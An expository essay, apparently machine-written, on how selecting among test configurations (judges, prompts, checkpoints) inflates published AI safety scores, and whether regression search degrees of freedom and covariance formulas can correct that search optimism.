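# Can search degrees of freedom correct safety scores chosen from many test configurations?

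## How choosing a test configuration can inflate a safety score

A language model's safety score is the share of test requests that the model handles without helping to cause harm. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and outsiders read them as evidence of how it will behave. There are usually several reasonable ways to run the test. If someone tries a few of them on the same requests and reports the best result, the published score will on average be too high, even if each result was a fair estimate before the choice. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the version in decision analysis, where people rank options by uncertain estimates of their value and the top-ranked option tends to turn out worse than estimated.

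### What goes into a score

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) ran a typical safety test. The model under test gives one answer to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public collection of requests for harmful material. A second language model, the judge, then labels each answer harmful or not harmful. Zhang reports the share of harmful answers, but developers more often report the share of safe ones. Anthropic calls this the "harmless response rate" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI calls it the "safe completion rate" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Here, a score always means the share of safe answers, so higher is better.

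A configuration is one full setting of such a test. It includes the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in its training), the prompt template (the fixed text around each request), the judge (the judging model and its instructions), and the sampling settings (which control how much randomness goes into each answer). *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the average rate at which models flipped between refusing and complying was 7.8% at the least random setting and 19.4% at a common, more random one. Where a judge or classifier gives a graded rating, someone must also pick the threshold above which an answer counts as unsafe.

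The checkpoint, the sampling settings and often the prompt template are part of the system that people will use, but the judge is usually only part of the test. Switching to a more lenient judge can therefore raise the safety score without making the product any safer, whereas switching to a better checkpoint can improve the product itself.

### The chance error in one score

Even when a single configuration is fixed in advance, its score depends partly on chance because the test has a limited number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these items as a random sample from a much larger population. If the true safe rate over that population is p and the test has n items, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 90% and 400 items, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

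The phrase "true rate" can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If the model always gives the same answers and the judge always gives the same labels, a score measures performance on those 400 requests with no chance error, and picking the better of two scores inflates nothing. Inflation appears when the score is used to estimate performance on requests outside the test set, which is surely how most readers interpret a safety score. From here on, a configuration's true score means its score over that wider population.

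The simple formula can also be badly wrong. Items that come in related groups carry less information than their number suggests, and on one reading-comprehension test Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. A safety test that repeats the same request in several languages would have this problem too. The bell-curve approximation also becomes doubtful with small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items. The approximation is even worse for safety scores near 100%. Zhang measured a harmful rate of 0.0% on HarmBench's 25 harassment requests, which gives a standard error of zero under the formula, and that cannot be right for 25 items.

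### The better of two equal configurations

Suppose two configurations both have a true score of 90%. An evaluator tests each on 400 requests and reports the higher result.

In a simplified first example, each of two results is equally likely to be exactly one standard error too high or one too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one result is too high, and the evaluator reports one that is too high. The reported score is too low only when both results are. On average, the reported score is therefore too high by (3 − 1)/4, or half a standard error.

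Real errors follow something closer to a bell curve. Call them E₁ and E₂, and let them be independent, each with mean zero and standard error s. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(E₁, E₂) = (E₁ + E₂)/2 + |E₁ − E₂|/2

The two errors average zero in expectation, so the expected inflation is half the expected distance between them. The difference E₁ − E₂ has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the mean absolute size of a normal variable centered on zero is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Half of √(2/π) × √2 × s is s/√π, or about 0.56 standard errors. In the example that is 0.85 points, so the evaluator will on average report about 90.85% for a system whose true score is 90%.

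This expected excess, the reported score minus the true score of the winning configuration, is called search optimism. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define the same quantity for public leaderboards of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*. They point out that each entry's score is unbiased on its own, and that ranking the entries by score introduces the bias. Among equally good entries, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

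The search optimism here is less than one point, but it grows with the number of candidates, the configurations among which the evaluator chooses. Smith and Winkler calculated that it is 0.85 standard errors for three equal and independent candidates, and for ten it is 1.54. The usual error bars give little protection because they are drawn around a score that is already too high. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time for one configuration chosen in advance, 4.9% for the better of two, and 22% for the best of ten.

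The candidates' errors are usually correlated rather than independent, because configurations normally face the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones. Miller expects scores on shared questions to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the search optimism falls to √((1 − ρ)/π) standard errors. For two prompts that differ by a few words, a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 seems plausible, which gives a search optimism between 0.40 and 0.18 standard errors. Running the same configuration twice and keeping the better run is also selection, and the correlation then depends on how much the answers vary between runs.

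### Luck and real differences

If fresh test items are available, scoring the winner on them corrects search optimism. These items are called held-out because they played no part in the choice. The winner scored well partly because some of the original requests happened to suit it, and this luck does not carry over to held-out items. The winner above has an expected score of 90% on 400 new requests.

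*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a routine for social scientists who label texts with language models. Researchers try out prompts freely on a small part of their labelled data, compare a fixed list of prompts on a larger part, and keep the last 20–30% for scoring the winning prompt. The routine involves no training, but without the split the winning prompt's score would still be overstated, because the same data would be used to choose the prompt and to score it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which deals with systems that repeatedly revise themselves and keep the best-scoring revisions, recommends publishing a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection.

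Holding items back makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator has only 400 requests and sets half of them aside, the final standard error is 2.1 points instead of 1.5. In the example of two equal, independent candidates, the better-of-two score is biased upward, but its root-mean-square error is exactly one standard error, the same as for an unselected score. The held-out half therefore gives an unbiased score that is typically further from the truth than the selected score from all 400. Overstating safety is probably worse than understating it, which favours holding items back, but the lost precision explains the appeal of a correction that could use all the data.

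Testing on fresh items does not remove a systematic difference, which is a gap between configurations that would remain with unlimited test items. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73) when developers' software called it directly with no system prompt, and 99.53% (± 0.08) on the company's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. New requests would reproduce a gap of that size. A developer who reported only the higher figure would mislead anyone who builds on the bare model, but this would not be search optimism, because the figure would be accurate for the consumer site.

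Judges can create the same sort of gap without any change in the tested model. Zhang had one judge model label the same stored answers under twelve wordings of its instructions, and one model's harmful rate moved by 24 points between them. Chance in which requests were drawn cannot explain that difference, since the standard error with 400 requests is at most 2.5 points. Some wordings made the judge stricter. An evaluator who chooses a lenient wording can repeatedly confirm the high score on held-out items, but finding out whether the wording is too lenient takes human labels or another outside standard, which Zhang did not have. OpenAI similarly warns that readers should not generally treat scores from its earlier system cards as directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

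Most real searches inflate a score through both systematic differences between configurations and luck. When someone picks the best-scoring of twelve judge wordings, for example, correcting for search optimism can at best remove the part of the gain that comes from luck.

### Two things a report might estimate

If the two configurations instead have true scores of 91% and 89%, and each is tested on its own 400 requests, the better one wins about 83% of the time.

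A report could estimate the true score of the configuration the evaluator chose, which is either 91% or 89%. Or it could estimate the average score from repeating the whole procedure: drawing new requests, testing both configurations, keeping the one that scores higher, and using it on requests that weren't in the test. That average is 0.83 × 91 + 0.17 × 89, or about 90.7%, which is not the true score of either configuration.

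*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true score of the configuration chosen by an automated prompt search from a broader target, the performance of the search procedure. The procedure's performance is the expected score, on a new item, of whatever configuration a search with a given budget returns, averaged over the test items the search might have used and over the search's own randomness. A company that reruns its prompt search for every release can use that number, but someone deciding whether to deploy a particular checkpoint needs the true score of the chosen configuration.

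Search optimism in this example is 0.54 points, less than the 0.85 for equal candidates, because luck decides the winner less often. Subtracting it from the reported score corrects the score on average over many repetitions of the routine. But no correction based on search optimism can reveal the error in a single score, which may be three points too high or one point too low.

### What the evaluator wrote down

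What anyone can do about a selected score afterwards depends heavily on the surviving record.

The best case is a full score table, which records every candidate's result on every test item. An analyst can use it to measure how correlated the candidates' errors are and how much their scores differ, and to repeat the selection many times on resampled items. Xu and colleagues start from such a table, with one row per task and one column per model.

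Sometimes only the number of candidates is known, as when a developer mentions having tried eight prompts. That number isn't enough to determine the search optimism. Even with two equally good candidates whose errors are not negatively correlated, it can be anywhere from zero to 0.56 standard errors. A more useful number is the effective number of candidates, which is how many independent candidates would produce the same search optimism. Without the table, that number has to come from an assumption.

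Often the evaluator keeps no record of the configurations tried. For example, an evaluator might read fifty answers and notice that the judge has marked some of them harmful although they discourage the dangerous act. The evaluator rewrites the judge's instructions, sees the score rise from 91% to 94%, and stops. The new instructions may well be better. A log would show two configurations, but the candidates also include those the evaluator would have tried if the data had been different, and no list of completed runs contains them. If the first fifty answers had shown a different fault, the evaluator would have changed something else, perhaps the prompt template. With a first score of 95%, the evaluator might not have tried a second configuration. An informal selection is a choice like this one, made by judgement with no written rule and no complete list of candidates.

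Better documentation would help. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators who refine a test in stages document what they changed at each iteration, why they changed it, and how the results moved. But the guidance mainly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing, so it does not apply to many of the scores discussed here. Even a careful record would also omit the changes evaluators would have made if the data had been different.

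For regression, the statistician Ryan Tibshirani defined search degrees of freedom, which measure the extra optimism that comes from using the data to choose the model. The measure averages over the data sets that could have occurred, including those that would have led to a different choice, so it seems to cover exactly what the evaluator's log leaves out. Can it correct a reported safety score when the choice was informal and nobody kept a list of what they tried?

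## What search degrees of freedom measure

In a regression, an analyst predicts an outcome, such as blood pressure, from other variables, called predictors, such as age and weight. A regression typically fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Statisticians have long known the average size of this gap when the analyst fixes the predictors in advance. Tibshirani (2015), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, asked how much larger the gap becomes when the analyst also uses the data to choose the predictors.

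### Degrees of freedom as a covariance

Suppose there are n observations, and each outcome yᵢ is a true mean μᵢ plus noise:

yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

The noise terms have mean zero, share one variance σ², and are uncorrelated with each other. A fitting procedure f takes the whole list of outcomes and returns a fitted value fᵢ for each observation. Its degrees of freedom are

df(f) = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(fᵢ, yᵢ)

The covariance is taken over imaginary repetitions of the study, with the same predictors and true means but fresh noise each time. It is large when a fitted value tends to rise and fall with its own outcome. The degrees of freedom are zero for a procedure that ignores the data and n for one that returns every outcome unchanged.

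*Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) works through a procedure that predicts the overall average for everyone. Each outcome makes up 1/n of the average, so its covariance with its prediction is σ²/n, and the n covariances add up to σ². Dividing by σ² gives one degree of freedom for one estimated number. Least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors, has p degrees of freedom on p fixed predictors if none is redundant. Because of cases like these, statisticians interpret degrees of freedom as the effective number of parameters.

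### The link to optimism

The test error uses a second set of outcomes, y′, with the same true means as y and new noise. The training error is the sum of (yᵢ − fᵢ)², and the test error is the sum of (y′ᵢ − fᵢ)², where the fitted values fᵢ come from y in both cases. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives a short proof of how the two errors relate.

For one observation in the test set, the error is y′ᵢ − fᵢ = ε′ᵢ + (μᵢ − fᵢ). The new noise has nothing to do with the fit, so when we square this and take the average, the cross term vanishes:

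E(y′ᵢ − fᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − fᵢ)²

In the training set the error is yᵢ − fᵢ = εᵢ + (μᵢ − fᵢ). The fit has already used εᵢ, so the cross term stays:

E(yᵢ − fᵢ)² = σ² + E(μᵢ − fᵢ)² − 2Cov(yᵢ, fᵢ)

Subtracting the second line from the first and summing over the observations gives

E(test error) − E(training error) = 2 Σ Cov(yᵢ, fᵢ) = 2σ² × df(f)

The left-hand side is the procedure's optimism. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so the identity also covers procedures that search through many models before choosing one. With 20 observations and three predictors fixed in advance, the training error is too low by 6σ² in total, or 0.3σ² per observation. An analyst can add that amount back to get an unbiased estimate of the test error.

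### Best subset selection and the lasso

Best subset selection tries every set of k predictors, fits each set by least squares, and keeps the one with the smallest training error. Tibshirani mostly studies a version in which the analyst sets a penalty λ instead of a size, and the procedure minimizes

½ × training error + λ × (number of predictors used)

The lasso, a popular alternative, penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients instead:

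½ × training error + λ × Σ|βⱼ|

This penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects predictors too. It also pulls the remaining coefficients toward zero, which statisticians call shrinkage.

Both procedures use the data to choose predictors, but for the lasso this search adds no degrees of freedom beyond the average number of predictors selected. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proved that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom, and *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) covers arbitrary sets of predictors, including redundant ones.

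An example with one predictor shows why. Let z be its least-squares coefficient, and suppose both procedures drop the predictor unless z is above 2 or below -2. If z rises from 1.99 to 2.01, best subset selection moves its estimate from 0 to 2.01. The lasso moves its estimate only from 0 to 0.01, because it also subtracts 2 from any positive coefficient it keeps. When noise changes z, the lasso's estimate changes by the same amount if the predictor is in the model and not at all if it is out, so its average response is the probability of selection. Best subset selection has the same average response plus a jump at the threshold, and the jump adds covariance.

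The same thing happens with many predictors. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) explain in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* that shrinkage makes the lasso's fitted values change continuously with the data, whereas the fitted values from best subset selection jump when a change in the data changes which predictors are selected. In Tibshirani's terms, selection gives the lasso a surplus of degrees of freedom, and shrinkage creates a deficit that exactly cancels it.

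This cancellation can easily fail. *Degrees of Freedom in Penalized Regression* (Bernardi, Canale and Stefanucci, 2025) shows this for the adaptive lasso, which sets a separate penalty for each predictor using a first fit to the same data. Under conditions that usually hold in practice, the adaptive lasso's degrees of freedom exceed the number of predictors it selects. Analysts often use that number as the degrees of freedom.

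Tibshirani compared best subset selection and the lasso in a simulation with 20 observations and 10 predictors. The predictors came in two blocks, of four and six, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 within each block. The true model used the first block and one predictor from the second. Tibshirani drew 100 sets of outcomes, ran each procedure at ten penalty levels, and estimated the covariances directly. The lasso's degrees of freedom matched the average number of predictors it selected. Best subset selection used about 9 degrees of freedom when it selected slightly fewer than 3 predictors on average.

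Fitting all ten predictors without selection would have used 10 degrees of freedom. By the optimism identity, the selected model's training error was too low by about 0.9σ² per observation, three times the correction an analyst would make by counting three predictors. Hastie and colleagues found the same pattern with 70 observations and 30 predictors. The pattern also held for forward stepwise selection, which adds the most helpful predictor at each step instead of trying every set.

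Correcting only for the final model is an old mistake. In 1992, the statistician Leo Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community", as Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016) recall in *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*.

### What makes a search expensive

Tibshirani found an exact formula for the case of orthogonal predictors, which are uncorrelated with one another and scaled to the same unit length. It also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. With orthogonal predictors, best subset selection simply keeps every coefficient whose estimate is at least t = √(2λ) away from zero. If θᵢ is the true value of coefficient i and φ is the height of the standard bell curve, then

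df = E(number selected) + (t/σ) × Σ [φ((t − θᵢ)/σ) + φ((t + θᵢ)/σ)]

The second term is the search degrees of freedom. When an estimate crosses the threshold, the fitted coefficient jumps by t. The bracket, divided by σ, gives the probability density of the estimate near the threshold on either side of zero, where keeping and dropping the predictor are nearly tied. The second term is the size of the jump times this density, added up over the predictors.

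The table applies the formula to 100 orthogonal predictors with a noise variance of 1. The fourth column gives the number of possible subsets of the expected size, after rounding that size to a whole number.

| True coefficients | Threshold t | Expected number selected | Subsets of that size | Search degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1.00 | 31.7 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 48.4 |
| All zero | 0.67 | 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 42.9 |
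| Ten equal to 8, the rest zero | 4 | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| Ten equal to 8, the rest zero | 8 | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 31.9 |
| All equal to 8 | 8 | 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 319 |

In the first two rows, no predictor has any real effect. Search degrees of freedom peak there at 31.7 predictors, even though 50 is the size with the most possible subsets, about 700 times as many as at the peak. Tibshirani admits to having no fully satisfying intuition for this, but the formula gives a mechanical reason. A lower threshold puts more estimates near the boundary but makes each jump smaller, and the product of the number of such estimates and the jump size is largest when the threshold equals one standard deviation of the noise.

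In the middle rows, ten predictors have strong effects. At a threshold of 4, the procedure picks the same ten in almost every repetition, so the search adds only about a tenth of a degree of freedom, even though there are 17 trillion subsets of size ten. Raising the threshold to 8 leaves only about five predictors. The number of subsets falls to 75 million, but the search degrees of freedom rise to 32, because the ten strong predictors are now all borderline and which ones are selected depends on noise. If the ten effects are weak, with true coefficients of 1, the curve of search degrees of freedom looks much like the one with no effects.

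Search degrees of freedom depend on how many models were nearly tied and how much noise there was to affect the choice between them. The number of models considered is a poor predictor on its own.

Mikkelsen and Hansen proved a related result without assuming orthogonal predictors. When the lasso selects predictors and least squares refits them, the search degrees of freedom equal −λ times the rate at which the expected number of selected predictors changes with λ, the lasso penalty. The search therefore adds few degrees of freedom if a small change in the penalty would barely change the number selected. With orthogonal predictors, λ is the threshold itself, so the fourth row of the table can serve as a check. Raising the threshold of 8 by 1% lowers the expected number selected by about 0.32, and 0.32 divided by 0.01 is 32. Mikkelsen and Hansen also proved that penalized best subset selection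 always has more degrees of freedom than its expected number of selected predictors, even when the predictors are correlated.

### The general definition and a modified one

For procedures other than best subset selection, Tibshirani defines the search cost in two steps. First, take whatever set of predictors A the procedure selected and refit it by least squares without shrinkage. Then subtract the degrees of freedom that least squares would use if A had been fixed from the start:

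sdf(f) = df(least-squares refit on A) − E[rank(A)]

The rank is the number of predictors in A after leaving out redundant ones. Best subset selection already uses least squares, so the refit changes nothing. Ridge regression has zero search degrees of freedom, as it should, because it shrinks coefficients but keeps every predictor.

The lasso has nonzero search degrees of freedom under this definition, even though its total degrees of freedom equal the expected number of selected predictors. With orthogonal predictors, its search degrees of freedom are exactly those of best subset selection with the same expected number of selected predictors. With correlated predictors, they were usually lower in Tibshirani's simulations. The exceptions came mainly when the lasso selected few predictors and many had real effects, where its search degrees of freedom could be about as high as those of best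 subset selection.

Wang and colleagues see two problems with this definition. First, it measures a procedure's search degrees of freedom on a different procedure, the refit. For the lasso, the expected number of selected predictors plus the search degrees of freedom does not equal the lasso's own degrees of freedom. Second, the definition needs a list of selected predictors, and many procedures don't produce a meaningful one. A regression tree, for example, divides the observations into groups by whether some predictor is above or below a cut-off, then predicts the average within each group. Much of its search is for the cut-offs, which a list of the predictors it used would not include.

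Their modified search degrees of freedom start from the fact that many fits are weighted sums of the outcomes. Write the fitted values as S(y)y, where S(y) is a table of weights that may itself depend on the data. Then

msdf(f) = df(f) − E[trace of S(y)]

The trace adds up the weight that each outcome has in its own fitted value. If the weights were fixed beforehand, the trace would equal the degrees of freedom, so the degrees of freedom beyond the trace come from using the data to set the weights. When a procedure selects predictors and then applies least squares, the two definitions agree. For a tree, the trace is the number of groups. In simulations with 100 observations, Wang and colleagues found that a tree with one split, and so two groups, had 5.7 degrees of freedom with one predictor to split on and 9.9 with ten.

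The modified version seems closer to what a safety evaluation needs, because an evaluator chooses among judges and prompt templates, which aren't predictors in a regression. It doesn't make the search degrees of freedom any easier to calculate, though. Spuck and Berger (2026), in *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom*, note that exact formulas are still unavailable for many data-driven procedures. They study models in which trees determine how the effect of one predictor varies with the others. With 100 observations, the simulated search degrees of freedom ranged from 3.4 for two predictors and one split to 33.9 for ten predictors and five splits. They then fitted a regression formula to the simulated values so that other analysts could look up the degrees of freedom.

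Their simulations contain no real effects because they follow the statistician Ye's argument that this case gives the highest degrees of freedom. That may be a reasonable rule for trees, but it fails badly for best subset selection, where the table above shows 319 search degrees of freedom with strong effects everywhere and at most 48 with none. An analyst who simulates pure noise to get a cautious correction could therefore end up with one that is far too small.

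### The "flawed metaphor" objection

Janson and colleagues call effective degrees of freedom "a flawed metaphor" in the title of their paper. They object to treating the number as a measure of a model's size or complexity, because a larger model can have fewer degrees of freedom than a smaller one inside it, and a model can have more than the full set of predictors should allow.

The simplest example from Janson and colleagues has two observations and two predictors, and each predictor affects a different observation. Both observations have true mean A and a noise variance of 1. Best subset selection with one predictor keeps the larger outcome as its fitted value and predicts zero for the other. If A is zero, this uses about 1.64 degrees of freedom, which seems reasonable for a choice between two one-parameter models. If A is 10,000, it uses about 5,630 in their simulation, while a model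 with both predictors uses exactly 2.

The reason is again that a near-tie produces a large jump. Tiny differences in noise determine which fitted value is about 10,000 and which is zero. For large A, the degrees of freedom are about 0.56 × A. The factor 0.56 is the search optimism, in standard errors, for the better of two equal configurations, and the winning outcome is too high by only that amount. The degrees of freedom are much larger because they also depend on the distance between the two possible fits.

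Janson and colleagues also prove that this happens more generally. Best subset selection restricts the fitted values to a set that is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed fits can pass through fits that are not allowed. For least squares restricted to any closed set of this kind, there are true means at which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

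A more ordinary example in the paper has 50 observations and 15 predictors. Best subset selection and forward stepwise selection both used more than 15 degrees of freedom for several subsets with fewer than all 15 predictors. Janson and colleagues say they generated a few data sets before finding one that showed the effect clearly, then measured the effect precisely on new simulated noise. The numbers for this data set are therefore trustworthy, but they don't show how common such cases are.

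I think the objection matters less for correcting a score than the title suggests, if one keeps to the identity. Janson and colleagues accept that degrees of freedom measure optimism, since they define them that way. The unlimited growth in degrees of freedom is also less alarming when expressed as optimism. As the noise variance σ² shrinks, the degrees of freedom grow roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so the optimism, 2σ² × df, still shrinks toward zero. The objection does rule out guessing the optimism from the apparent size of the search, because two candidates can be enough to produce any number of degrees of freedom.

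### What the calculation needs

Because the covariance averages over possible data sets, f must give an output for each of them. For best subset selection, a computer can easily run the same rule on thousands of simulated data sets. The rule must include every choice that depended on the data. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* that if an analyst uses the outcomes to decide how many predictors to select, the degrees of freedom must account for that decision. The definition still makes sense in principle for the evaluator who rewrote a judge's instructions after reading fifty answers, but nobody can compute the degrees of freedom without knowing that person's unwritten rule.

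The calculation also needs the noise variance σ², which has to be the same for every observation. Mikkelsen and Hansen found that estimating it from the data made their estimates of prediction error less accurate, and that this hurt model selection most with orthogonal predictors. Labels of "safe" and "harmful" don't have a constant variance. It is almost zero for a request that the model always refuses and high for one that it refuses half the time.

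Even with a written rule and a known variance, the exact formula contains the true coefficients, which the analyst is trying to learn. Workarounds such as Ye's method of perturbing the data and refitting all require running the selection again. The assumption of normally distributed noise matters less, because the definition and the optimism identity don't use it, and Mikkelsen and Hansen's results changed little when they repeated their simulations with heavy-tailed and skewed noise.

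Finally, the identity applies to squared error. Least squares fits the coefficients to the noise, so a regression's training error is too low even for a single model fixed in advance. A safety score from a single configuration fixed in advance has no such bias. The units also differ, since 2σ² × df is a gap between two sums of squares and an evaluator cannot subtract it directly from a safe rate of 94%.

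## Turning the idea into a correction for one chosen configuration

When an evaluator tests several configurations and publishes one score, the choice of configuration varies with the noise, as the fitted values do in regression. If we treat that choice as the output, we get an exact formula for search optimism. Tibshirani's paper covers only regression and doesn't contain this formula, but the derivation is short.

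### The covariance formula for a winner

Number the candidates from 1 to K. Let Xₖ be candidate k's score on the test items and pₖ its true score. Let Cₖ equal 1 if the evaluator chooses candidate k and 0 otherwise. The reported score is then Σ CₖXₖ, the true score of the chosen configuration is Σ Cₖpₖ, and

E(reported score − true score) = Σ E[Cₖ(Xₖ − pₖ)] = Σ Cov(Cₖ, Xₖ)

The last step works because each score is unbiased before the choice, so Xₖ − pₖ averages zero. The average of its product with Cₖ is therefore their covariance.

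A candidate therefore adds to the overstatement if the evaluator is more likely to choose it when its score is high by chance. With two equal, independent configurations, each covariance is 0.28 standard errors, so the total overstatement is 0.56 standard errors. If the evaluator chooses by price alone, the covariances are zero and there is no search optimism.

The formula holds even if the scores are correlated, their standard errors differ, and their errors aren't normally distributed. It also holds for any selection rule, including a person's judgement. But the sum has to include the untried candidates too, with the scores they would have received.

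Tibshirani's degrees of freedom use the same kind of covariance, but an evaluator can't use them for this correction, even after converting the units. Suppose we treat two scores as the two observations in Janson and colleagues' example, where the fitted value is the winning score for the winner and zero for the loser. If both true safe rates are 90% and both standard errors are 1.5 points, this procedure has about 34.9 degrees of freedom. If the evaluator instead records failure rates and keeps the lower one, it has about −2.8, even though safety is overstated by 0.85 points in both cases. The degrees of freedom differ because the fitted values combine the choice with the size of the score, which depends on whether one counts successes or failures, while Cₖ reflects only the choice.

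The formula measures the gap between the reported score and the chosen configuration's true score. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of experiments that compare versions of a product, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish this from the gap between the reported score and the best candidate's true score. The difference between the two gaps is regret, the amount the evaluator loses by choosing a worse candidate. For two configurations with true scores of 91% and 89%, each tested on 400 requests, the reported score is on average 0.54 points above the chosen configuration's true score and 0.20 points above the better configuration's, so the average regret is 0.34 points.

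The formula also averages over every repetition of the test, including those whose scores go unpublished. Suppose a developer tests a single configuration whose true score is one standard error below a target, and publishes only if the measured score reaches the target. The measured score is unbiased across all repetitions, but the published scores are about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. This calculation comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, where a system keeps a revision only if it seems to be an improvement.

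### Twenty checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 400 requests and publishes the highest score. Every checkpoint has a true safe rate of 90%, so each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.87, so the expected overstatement is 1.87 × 1.5, or 2.8 points. The published score will average about 92.8%. (With exact binomial counts the overstatement is closer to 2.7 points, because a score near 100% has less room to rise than to fall.)

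Independence is unrealistic here because, as Chen and Li (2026) note in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, checkpoints trained from the same base model often succeed or fail together on the same prompts. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8. We can split each error into a part shared by all the checkpoints and a part specific to one checkpoint. The shared part averages zero and moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint wins or add to the average overstatement. The specific part has 20% of the variance, so its standard deviation is √0.2 × 1.5, or 0.67 points. The overstatement is therefore 1.87 × 0.67, or about 1.25 points. Three independent candidates would produce almost the same overstatement, so the effective number of candidates is about three.

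Real differences between the checkpoints also reduce the overstatement. *Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for this case when both the true scores and the errors follow bell curves:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected value of the largest of K standard normal draws. If the 20 true scores have the same standard deviation as the independent errors, h² is one half and σ is √2 × 1.5 points, so the overstatement falls from 2.8 to 2.0 points. If the true scores have twice the standard deviation of the errors, it falls to 1.25 points.

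The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. With independent errors and equal true rates, it is 3.8 points for 100 checkpoints and 4.9 for 1,000. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, it rose from 1.5 points with 3 candidates to 4.0 with 50, a ratio of 2.67. The bell-curve calculation gives 2.66.

Search optimism can make a later comparison safer. If the developer trains an updated version of the winning checkpoint and tests it on the same items, the comparison tends to be biased against the update, because luck inflated the old score and the update inherits only part of that luck. Chen and Li prove that with an exact paired test, reusing the old scores keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an update at or below the chosen level, such as 5%, however strongly the candidates are correlated. Reuse also requires fewer new evaluations, because 256 of them give 256 paired comparisons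 instead of 128. The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the recipe for the update before seeing the items, so it doesn't cover a developer who reads the checkpoint's failures and trains against them.

### Perfect scores

For a very safe model, choosing the best checkpoint can hide the failures completely. Suppose each checkpoint fails on 0.5% of requests. The probability that one checkpoint passes all 400 test requests is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 13%. The probability that at least one of 20 independent checkpoints does so is 1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰, or about 94%. A developer who publishes the best result will therefore nearly always publish a score of 100%.

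The overstatement is only 0.49 points, much less than in the previous example, but it is almost the entire failure rate. The bell-curve formula would give 0.66 points, which is impossible because no score can exceed the true rate of 99.5% by more than 0.5 points. Correlation reduces the overstatement here as well. If all 20 checkpoints fail on the same requests, the chance of a perfect score stays at 13%.

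A confidence limit is more useful here than an average correction. If a developer fixes one checkpoint in advance and sees no failures in 400 requests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.75%. If the checkpoint is instead the best of 20, the developer can divide the 5% error allowance by 20, which raises the limit to about 1.5%. This correction is valid however the checkpoints are correlated, but the developer has to know that 20 were tested.

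### Excess optimism

Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, study a form of selection closer to the safety case, because the estimates are unbiased until someone chooses among them.

Their starting point is the training error corrected with the optimism identity, which statisticians call Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. An analyst often computes it for many models and picks the one with the lowest value. That lowest value is usually too low, because some models have luckily low estimates. Excess optimism is the average shortfall:

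excess optimism = E(test error of the chosen model) − E(its SURE value)

Dividing this by 2σ² gives the excess degrees of freedom. For least-squares models selected by SURE, these equal the search degrees of freedom.

A published safety score corresponds to the lowest SURE value. Tibshirani and Rosset also prove that the chosen model's test error exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most the excess optimism. Their proof requires only an unbiased estimate for each candidate, so it also applies to safety scores. If an evaluator always takes the highest score, the expected regret is at most the search optimism. In the example with true scores of 91% and 89%, regret is about 0.35 points and search optimism is 0.54 points.

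Search optimism from taking the highest safety score is never negative if nobody fitted the test configurations to the test items. The highest score is on average at least as high as the best configuration's true score, and the chosen configuration's true score is no higher than the best one's. Tibshirani and Rosset could not prove that excess optimism is never negative in regression, because a regression fits its coefficients to the same data that the analyst uses to choose the model. In principle, a choice that adapts to the data might then beat every fixed choice.

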